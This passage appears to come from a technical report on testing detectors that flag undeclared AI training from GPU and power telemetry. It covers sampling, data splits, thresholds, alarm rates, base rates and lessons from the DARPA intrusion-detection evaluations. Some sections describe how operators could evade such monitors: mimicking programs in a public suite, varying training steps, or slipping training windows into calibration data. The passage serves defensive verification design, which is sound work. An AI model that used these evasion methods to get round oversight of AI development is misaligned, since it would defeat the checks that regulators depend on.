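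All the bounds by application assume that the builder drew the applications at random from the population of interest. If a detector flags only codes with large dense matrices, and the suite has none, the detector will pass no matter how many applications the suite contains. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the rate in another, unless something links the two. Inputs that cause errors can be almost absent from the test and still make up nearly all of real use.

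Resampling applications instead of windows does not make a hand-picked list of applications a random sample. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) recalculated the uncertainty of scores on MMLU, a test for language models, by resampling its 57 subjects instead of individual questions. The standard error rose only from 0.0040 to 0.0041. The paper cautions that the subjects are still not a random sample of all fields of knowledge.

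In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which addresses this problem for tests of language models. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the chance involved in selecting the questions. NIST recommends stating which accuracy a result describes, and shows how to estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

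The same distinction can apply to a detector suite, with applications in place of questions and runs in place of repeated answers. Reporting that the detector flagged 3% of the windows in the suite requires no assumption about sampling, but generalizing that rate to scientific computing as a whole requires a random sample or an argument that the suite resembles one.

The builder of a suite can get a random sample by listing the applications in a computing centre's job records for a year and drawing from the list. If the probability of drawing each application is proportional to its node-hours, the unweighted average of the sampled applications' false-positive rates estimates the rate per node-hour. Some owners will refuse to share their code, and the builder should count these refusals, since private codes may differ from public ones. A centre that runs only 40 applications could test all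 of them, which would leave only the variation between runs, inputs and days.

### Four ways to divide the data

The way a study splits its recordings between fitting and testing determines what is new to the detector in the test:

| Split by | What is new in the test | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window | Only the moment of recording | Recognition of a run the detector has partly seen |
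| Run | The run | Recognition of a familiar program |
| Application | The program | Behaviour on an unfamiliar program |
| Hardware model | The GPU | Transfer of familiar programs to another chip |

Splitting by window is the weakest test, especially when windows overlap. The 30-second windows in Rahman and Tajdari start every 15 seconds, so a random split would put some of the same readings in both the fitting data and the test data.

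The table below shows how the 2026 studies that report error rates treated their negative workloads.

| Study | Split | Negative programs in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari, main result | Run | Already known |
| Rahman and Tajdari, one workload left out | Application | New, but with no separate false-positive rate |
| Rahman and Tajdari, one GPU left out | Hardware model | Mostly known from other GPUs |
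| Gargiulo and Kulp, main result | Language model | Inference on new models; kernels possibly known |
| Kimpson | Day | Already known, apart from one trial with prefill |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Type of simulated load | Five types new to the detector |

Leaving out a GPU type turned out to be an easy test. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the detector to eight GPU types at a time and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was 100% accurate for eight of the nine and over 99% accurate for the B200. On the laptop GPU, it did better than a detector fitted only to other runs on that GPU, which was 95% accurate. But the detector fitted to eight GPU types had far more data, probably including many of the same programs on other chips, so its accuracy is little evidence of how it would perform on new programs. A suite that tests for both new programs and new GPU types should leave out an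 application and a GPU type together, since a program such as Linpack uses different parts of an H100 and a B200.

Kimpson's trial with prefill indicates how much an application-level holdout can change the estimated rate. Adding prefill to the reference recordings cut the share of prefill windows that the signature check flagged from 100% to 1 in 170. The lower figure is too optimistic because it comes from windows the check had learned from, but the difference is still very large. Similarly, the labelled classifier flagged 4% of prefill after fitting to that run, while a version fitted to separate recordings made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design flagged all of it.

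Holding out whole applications will usually raise the false-positive rate, although prefill is only one workload, and a detector trained on a hundred varied programs should do better on the next one. Rahman and Tajdari have already fitted the detector with each workload left out, so they could publish the rate for each of their 16 or 19 programs outside machine learning without recording anything new. For Gargiulo and Kulp, holding out a kernel such as sorting would mean putting all ten of its recordings on one side of the split.

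Closely related programs should also be kept together, in either the fitting data or the test data. If a proxy application is in the fitting data and its parent code is in the test data, the parent is only partly new. The same applies to one code listed under two names, or to two programs that spend most of their time in the same library routine.

Choices made while developing a detector can also leak information from the test. In the last of five rounds of adversarial testing, Rahman and Tajdari added more recordings of ordinary inference to improve the classifier. This was sensible, but it means the inference runs are not a random sample. They also chose the random forest because it did best in cross-validation, but the runner-up was only 0.07 points less accurate, so this choice can hardly have mattered.

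### Setting the threshold on other data

Tuning the threshold on the test suite makes the measured false-positive rate too low. In the extreme case, the builder sets the threshold just above the highest score of any negative, so the suite's false-positive rate is zero. If the scores are independent, the next score has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of exceeding the highest of the previous *n*. With one score for each of 12 applications, that chance is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

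Gargiulo and Kulp show this effect with an extra rule that looks for the power dip of an optimiser update. The rule changes a verdict from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and mostly low in frequency. They set the required depth to the smallest value at which the rule relabelled none of their inference or non-AI recordings so, as they point out, it adds no false alarms on those recordings by construction. When they set the depth on some of the recordings and tested the rule on the others, the required depth was smaller, and the rule did add false alarms.

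A separate set of negatives removes this bias but leaves some uncertainty, because the threshold itself depends on which negatives were in the set. *VoteAlign* (2026), which concerns the detection of adversarial attacks, uses a rule that allows for this. Sort the *n* calibration scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the score with rank

*k* = min { *r* : Σ<sub>*i*=*r*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *α*)<sup>*i*</sup> *α*<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> ≤ *δ* }

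where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The true false-positive rate then exceeds *α* with probability at most *δ*. For *α* = 1%, *δ* = 5% and 1,000 scores, *k* is 996, so four scores lie above the threshold. Simply leaving the top 1%, or ten scores, above it would give a true rate over 1% more than half the time.

The smallest *n* for which the rule works at these settings is 299, as in the zero-flag case, because the arithmetic is the same. Kimpson and colleagues set their 1% thresholds on 200 simulated traces, so the false-positive rate on new traces from the same simulator could well be somewhat above 1%. They could simulate more traces, but someone testing real programs needs 299 independent applications and can't reach that number by counting multiple windows from the same application.

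The guarantee also holds only for the population that the calibration scores came from. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a filter for text produced by AI agents, whose threshold gave no false alarms in 192 calibration cases. On new request templates and document formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from another (36%). A training detector could fail in the same way when users start running a new scientific code.

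A threshold set from a small calibration set can be unstable. Kimpson's threshold is 0.629, the score that 5% of 340 calibration windows exceed. Those windows come from one decode run and one idle run, and resampling whole runs moves the threshold anywhere between 0.545 and 0.641. For the labelled classifier, 98.8% of the calibration windows scored exactly zero, so its threshold is also zero. It therefore flags any window it classifies as AI work if even one of its 500 decision trees votes for training.

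Adding difficult negatives to the calibration set can reduce recall. In one trial, Kimpson fitted the signature check to decode alone but set the threshold on both decode and idle. The unfamiliar idle windows had high scores, which raised the threshold to 0.786. The monitor then raised no false alarms on decode, but it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. This is another reason to report recall at the same threshold as the false-positive rate.

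### False alarms per hour

A monitor that runs continuously has no natural number of trials, so Kimpson counted alarms per hour. The monitor scores a five-second window every second. An alarm starts when the monitor flags three of five consecutive windows and ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

If alarms occur independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, their number in *E* hours follows the Poisson distribution:

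Pr(*k* alarms) = e<sup>−*λE*</sup>(*λE*)<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

The signature check raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of declared decode. For *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e<sup>−*λE*</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives

*λ* = ln 20 / *E* = 2.996 / 0.475 ≈ 6.3 alarms per hour

as the 95% upper bound. A silent half-hour is thus compatible with an alarm every ten minutes. When there are some alarms, the bound is the *λ* at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. The labelled classifier raised three on the same recordings, so its average was 6.3 an hour and its upper bound 16.3.

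The formula also gives the observation time needed. To show at 95% confidence that a monitor raises at most one false alarm a day, a verifier has to watch it for three days without a false alarm. Showing that it raises at most one a week takes three weeks without a false alarm.

Pooling different workloads can make the upper bound on the alarm rate misleadingly low. Kimpson reports one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work overall, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5 an hour. But the GPU was idle for 95% of that time, so the decode figure is more relevant to an operator whose GPUs serve a chatbot all day.

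The Poisson assumption is doubtful as well. Kimpson calls the bound approximate because overlapping windows make alarms correlated. False flags may also depend more on events than on elapsed time. For example, the signature check flagged the first window of every decode run and no other decode windows. A single flagged window does not trigger an alarm under this rule, but a stricter monitor might raise an alarm at every start. Its false alarms would then depend on how often the operator restarts the server, so the test should record the number of starts as well as the hours.

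Kimpson estimated the share of time in alarm separately, with a block bootstrap. This repeatedly rebuilds the data from randomly chosen one-minute blocks, which keeps neighbouring windows together. The method resamples whole runs when there are three or more, but the test day had only two decode runs, so the interval reflects variation within those runs. When there were no alarms, the interval was 0.0% to 0.0%. This is the same zero-width problem, so the Poisson bound better reflects the uncertainty.

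### A protocol

The following procedure combines these points for a suite of programs and a detector with an adjustable threshold.

1. Define the population, such as all GPU work outside AI at three named centres in one year. State whether a false positive means a flagged window, run, application or alarm.
2. List the applications in each stratum and draw a random sample. If that is impossible, say that the results describe only the suite.
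3. Choose the number of applications from the bound you need. If the budget allows only 12 per stratum, accept in advance that a perfect result will give a bound of 22%.
4. Divide the applications into three groups, for fitting, for setting the threshold and for testing. Keep all runs, inputs and close relatives of a program in the same group.
5. Record several runs of each on different days and on more than one GPU type, including start-up. Leave at least one GPU type out of the fitting data.
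6. Fit the detector, then set the threshold on the second group. If the target is a share of applications, use one score for each, such as its highest window score.
7. Freeze the detector and threshold, and run the test once. Include known training, so that recall and the false-positive rate come from the same threshold.
8. For each stratum, publish the number of applications, runs and windows, and how many of each the detector flagged. Give the correlation within applications if there are enough flags to estimate it, and an upper bound by application in every case.
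9. For a monitor, also publish the hours observed, the number of job starts and the number of alarms, separately for each kind of work.
10. If the results lead to any change in the detector or threshold, draw new applications for the next test.

If a suite has few applications, dividing them into three groups leaves too few in each. The builder can instead hold out one application at a time, fit the detector and set the threshold on the rest, and test on the one held out. This gives a rate for each application, but it requires one fit per application, and each rate is for a slightly different detector from the one the verifier will use.

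## From a benchmark rate to false alarms in use

An inspector with a list of flagged jobs needs to know how many of them really are training. That depends on both the detector's error rates and how common the targeted training is among the monitored jobs, and no test suite can measure the latter.

### How many flags are right

In a hypothetical month, a verifier monitors 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are the kind of training the rule targets. The detector has 99% recall, so it flags 99 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% per job, it also flags about 10 of the other 9,900 jobs, and 91% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 3% per job, it flags 297 of the others, and 25% of its flags are correct.

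In general,

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the base rate (the share of jobs that are targeted training), *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. With the same recall of 99%, the share of correct flags is:

| Share of jobs that are targeted training | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 79% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 25% |
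| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.3% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how common hidden training would be. If an agreement works, hidden training should be very rare, so the bottom rows are probably closer to real use than the top ones. About half the flags are wrong when the false-positive rate equals the base rate.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the standard version of this argument in computer security. An intrusion-detection system searches a computer network's activity for attacks. Axelsson imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which affects ten records. Even if the system catches every attack, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.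 Recall matters much less. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. There were no such experiments for intrusion detection, so this is an analogy, but inspectors may well take a fourth flag less seriously if the previous three were false alarms caused by ocean modelling.

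A verifier can raise the share of correct flags by screening jobs before using the detector. Suppose the compute ceiling described earlier clears 9,000 of the 9,900 innocent jobs because they are too small to matter. Training then makes up 100 of the remaining 1,000 jobs. A 3% false-positive rate now gives 27 false flags instead of 297, so 79% of flags are correct. But the remaining jobs include the largest simulations, which may be harder to tell from training. If the detector flags 20% of the 900 innocent jobs that remain, the share of correct flags falls to 35%. The verifier therefore needs the false-positive rate for large jobs, which may differ from the suite's overall rate.

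### From windows to alarms

The calculation above uses a false-positive rate per job, but most detectors produce one verdict per time window. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a rate of 1% produces about three false flags a day on each monitored feed, which might be one GPU or the power meter of a whole facility. A verifier with 1,000 feeds would get nearly 2,900 false flags a day. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% rate applies to 30-second windows. With one verdict every 30 seconds, that rate would produce about 88 false flags a day for each GPU running other work, if the work resembled their test set.

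If a single flagged window is enough to flag a job, longer jobs are more likely to be falsely flagged. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of *f* per window, the chance of at least one false flag in *k* windows is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At a rate of 1% per five-minute window, that chance is 21% for a two-hour job and 94% for a 24-hour job.

The usual remedy is to require several flags close together before raising an alarm. Kimpson required three in five consecutive windows. If errors were independent and the rate was 1%, the chance of three or more false flags in any given five windows would be about 1 in 100,000. Kimpson also tried rules from two in three to five in five on the test day. With every rule, the signature check detected all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised at most two false alarms on decode and four on an idle GPU.

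Such a rule removes scattered errors but not persistent ones. If the false flags all come from one chemistry code, the rule will still raise an alarm on every run of that code. A suite that reports results for each application shows which kind of error a detector makes.

### A test that runs for a day

Kimpson and colleagues developed a more systematic way to combine windows. Their main detector tracks the slowly drifting frequency of a training cycle in a facility's power draw and gives each five-minute window a score. They then turn the scores into a verdict on the whole run:

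1. Compare the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from a facility whose main workload is inference. If *m* of these score at least as high, set *p* = (1 + *m*) / 5,001.
2. Calculate *e* = 1 / (2√*p*).
3. Multiply together the *e* values of all the windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

A typical inference window has a *p* of around 0.5 and an *e* of about 0.7, so it lowers the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an *e* of about 35, so two in a row at the start would raise an alarm after ten minutes.

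When the facility runs only inference, *e* averages no more than 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games without borrowing. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most 1 in 1,000. The chance of a false alarm is likewise at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%). A simpler rule, which counts flagged windows, raised two. But that rule caught fewer hidden runs, and it requires the verifier to fix the observation time in advance.

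Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. Within six hours, the day-long test caught every run that used one version of this method. For another version, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Combining windows therefore reduced false alarms while still catching most of the hidden training, at least in simulation.

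The 0.1% limit assumes that the windows are independent when there is no large training run. A background job that lasts for weeks could break this assumption by raising the scores of many windows together. The limit also assumes that the real facility resembles the simulated one. A simulation code with a steady one-second cycle might score above all 5,000 inference windows every time, and the test would then raise an alarm within ten minutes on every run. The periodic control loads described earlier show that this is a realistic concern.

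Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could calibrate the detector on the facility's own power traces, if it knows that they contain no training. The false-alarm rate would then be much more relevant to that facility, but the operator could cheat by slipping training into the traces. In Kimpson's study, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold made the signature check miss every window of one hidden training run. The check also flagged less of the declared work, so a verifier could easily mistake the sabotage for an improvement.

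Kimpson therefore recommends regularly giving the monitor known training to see whether it raises an alarm. The known training has to resemble the training an operator might hide. In the sabotaged example, the check still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

### The DARPA evaluations and their artificial traffic

Intrusion detection provides the closest precedent for a test set whose artificial background gave misleading results. In 1998 and 1999 DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion-detection systems. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) is the organisers' own account.

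The laboratory built a small network that imitated an Air Force base. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. A few real computers appeared on the network as thousands. The organisers modelled the amount and mix of traffic on one real base. Artificial traffic let them attack the machines without disturbing a working base and share the recordings without exposing private messages. Builders of a detector suite have a similar reason to prefer artificial workloads, since cloud customers rarely want to publish their code.

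The 1998 evaluation included 38 types of attack, and the 1999 evaluation included 58. In 1999 eight groups entered 18 systems, and the best four detected 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with no more than ten false alarms a day. The recordings became a standard test set. More than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data by the time Lippmann and colleagues wrote their account.

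McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody had shown the artificial traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. The organisers had published evidence that it resembled real traffic in some ways, such as the frequency of words in emails. But false alarms often come from unusual traffic. Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the artificial traffic included them.

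There was also too little traffic. On the four days that McHugh checked, it averaged 9–51 kilobits a second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, compared with 500 for one university building with about 100. The organisers reported false alarms per day, which increase with traffic even if the detector stays the same. McHugh estimated that realistic traffic could raise that number ten- to a hundredfold.

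DARPA had also set a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but did not make clear whether this meant 0.1% of packets, of connections or of something else. McHugh argued that the right unit is the amount of data a system uses to make one decision, which may differ between systems.

### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested these suspicions with a deliberately crude detector that checks a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. It records which values occur during a training period, then raises an alarm at any new value, at most once a minute. They ran it on the 1999 recordings, which contained traces of 177 attacks, and then on the same recordings mixed with an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server.

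| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

The crude detector found 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic using the third byte of the sender's address, a result that would have put it among the best systems of 1999. It worked because only 29 outside addresses had contacted the base during the attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a new address usually meant an attack. In contrast, the university server had 24,924 visitors' addresses, and more than half of them first appeared in the second half of the recording.

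The time-to-live counter, which drops by one each time a router forwards a packet, also revealed attacks. Mahoney and Chan think the counter was often lower by one on hostile packets because the organisers sent attacks and ordinary traffic from different physical machines.

In the first row, the detector raised no false alarms on the mixed traffic because it raised no alarms at all. This was presumably because the real traffic in training had contained every possible value of that byte.

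More serious detectors had the same weakness. One of Mahoney and Chan's own systems, allowed 100 false alarms each time, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. Most of the detections it lost in the mixed traffic had relied on clues with no plausible connection to the attack, such as an unfamiliar address contacting a public web server.

The comparison has limits. The real traffic came from one server and was about three years newer than the simulated traffic, so age could explain some of the difference. The real traffic also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, so it was not free of attacks. Still, these problems can hardly explain why a one-byte detector did so well on the original data.

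*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes the data as still widely used despite its known artifacts. Few other public datasets had complete packets, because most real traffic can't be released for privacy reasons.

### What carries over to training detectors

The builder of a suite can easily copy the crude detector test by taking one counter at a time, such as GPU temperature, and checking how well it separates training from other work. If the training runs were all long and the other runs short, temperature might separate them very well just because the GPU had more time to warm up during training. The builder would then have to record long simulations and short training runs before trusting any result.

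Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated attacks and added real background traffic, but this remedy carries over only partly. The power draws of separate machines add up, so a builder can imitate a facility meter by combining a recorded training run with real jobs. Counters on a single GPU can't be added this way, because two jobs that each keep a GPU 70% busy can't make it 140% busy, and they slow each other down. The builder has to run them together.

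Later work in security generalised these lessons. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Arp and colleagues, studies common mistakes in the field. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists that paper's ten pitfalls, which include unrepresentative samples, neglect of base rates, accidental clues that separate the classes, and testing only in the laboratory. To avoid the last of these, a training detector that does well on a suite should next be tried on a working cluster, with no consequences for anyone, before any operator faces an inspection because of a flag.

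Kimpson cites Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World* for the point that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when the range of permitted behaviour is open-ended. This problem may be easier to solve in AI governance than in network security. A network operator can't ask every visitor to announce their packets in advance, but an agreement could require data centres to declare every workload, which would make any undeclared workload an anomaly by definition. This approach suits a dedicated inference facility much better than a university cluster, where researchers write new programs every week.

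### When a suite goes out of date

A suite becomes outdated as hardware and software change. A new GPU may handle double precision differently, and a library update may turn on emulation without any change to the program that calls the library. The web requests in the 1999 recordings all used HTTP/1.0, while Mahoney and Chan's newer traffic also included HTTP/1.1. McHugh expected evaluations of commercial intrusion detectors to be out of date within a few months, because the products changed constantly.

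Every suite therefore needs a version number that covers the programs and their inputs, compilers, libraries, drivers, GPU types, labels and weights. The detector needs its own version number, since a new threshold is enough to change the result. When a new version of the suite comes out, the builder should run both the old and the new detector on both versions. Here is an invented example of the false-positive rates:

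| | 2026 suite | 2027 suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 detector | 2% | 5% |
| 2027 detector | 1% | 3% |

The detector improved on both suites, but the work became harder to classify, so anyone who saw only the published result for each year, 2% and then 3%, would think the detector had got worse. The DARPA evaluations didn't allow this kind of comparison between years. According to McHugh, the 1998 evaluation had at least an approximate unit for false alarms, but the 1999 one had none.

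If developers keep the raw telemetry from each version, they can test a new detector on it without running the programs again, though old recordings can't show how a program behaves on a new chip. A sensible policy is to retest when a new GPU generation or major library version comes into use, when the detector changes, and when false alarms in the field start to cluster on one application. Retesting on a fixed schedule is also useful, but once a year may be too infrequent for a busy research machine, since Karimi and colleagues' classifier for jobs on Summit lost much of its accuracy within three months.

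### Public and withheld suites

If a suite is public, outsiders can find its mistakes. Mahoney and Chan could expose the artifacts in the DARPA data only because they could download it. McHugh relied on the published record as far as possible, and he had trouble judging some choices because the organisers had not explained them.

The drawback of a public suite is that developers will tune their detectors to it, perhaps without meaning to. In the 1998 evaluation, nearly all the attacks that needed a response targeted a handful of machines. McHugh pointed out that an entrant could have configured a system to watch only those machines, which would have cut false alarms while keeping to the letter of the rules. He did not accuse anyone of doing this. A training detector could likewise learn to recognise the 30 programs in a public suite and let them through without an alarm. Its false-positive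 rate on the suite would then be a poor guide to its rate on other programs.

A public suite also helps operators who want to hide training. If the detector has learned not to flag LAMMPS, an operator can try to make training look like LAMMPS. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their suggested list of hardware rhythms carries a similar risk, because an operator who knew the list could adjust the training cycle to match one of the rhythms.

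Keeping the suite secret reduces both problems but requires trust in whoever holds it. A secret suite could contain a giveaway like the time-to-live counter for years without anyone noticing. An operator accused based on a secret test would also have good reason to complain.

The 1999 evaluation used a mixture. Entrants received three weeks of recordings to develop their systems. Three months later they received two more weeks, without being told where the attacks were, and sent back their lists of alarms. A detector suite could improve on this as follows:

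- Publish the selection rules, the recording procedure and a development set that covers every stratum.
- Let an independent body draw the test programs from the same strata and run the detector itself, so that developers never handle the test data.
- Publish each test set after using it, and draw a new one for the next test.

The difference between a detector's rates on the development set and the test set then roughly measures how far its developers have tuned it to the public programs. Publishing old test sets lets outsiders check them, but only after the result has been used. The main drawback is the constant need for new programs, which is serious because even a single test needs dozens of applications in each stratum to give a useful bound.

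### What to tell a regulator

A regulator has to decide what to do with a flag and how many people to hire, and a single percentage is not enough for either. A useful report would state:

- what a flag means: training of any kind, training above a compute threshold, or any undeclared work;
- the versions of the suite and detector, the GPU types and the date of the test;
- the results for each stratum, as set out in the earlier protocol;
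- the kinds of work that the suite leaves out;
- the expected number of false alarms a month at the facilities in question, and the rule that turns flagged windows into alarms;
- the share of alarms that would be right under several assumptions about how common targeted training is;
- the events that would require a new test.

The regulator also needs to estimate how much work checking the flags will take. McHugh suggests counting all alerts, true and false, and converting them into hours of staff time. In the invented month at the start of this section, a 3% false-positive rate gives 396 flags in total. If each takes four hours to check, that is 1,584 hours, enough work for about ten full-time inspectors. At 0.1% there are 109 flags, which three inspectors could check.

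The same arithmetic can set a target rate. If the inspectors have time for 50 false flags a month, the rate among the 9,900 innocent jobs must not exceed 0.5%. To show this with a suite, using the bound by application from the previous section, a developer would need about 600 randomly drawn applications without a single flag. A regulator who wants a rate this low will therefore have to rely partly on a trial period at real facilities.

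The false-positive rates in the research so far were mostly chosen for experiments. Kimpson and colleagues chose 1% for a five-minute window and 0.1% for a run, and Heim and colleagues thought that even 5% might be too high for cloud providers reporting their customers. These rates can't be compared directly because their units and the consequences of an error differ. For example, a 1% rate may be tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call but far too high if it leads to a shutdown.

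Nuclear safeguards offer a model for the gentler response. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls an anomaly, which prompts an investigation but does not by itself mean that a state has broken its agreement. The operator might have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work. Under this procedure, a chemistry group whose code sets off the detector could explain the job once, and the verifier could add a recording of the job to the suite.
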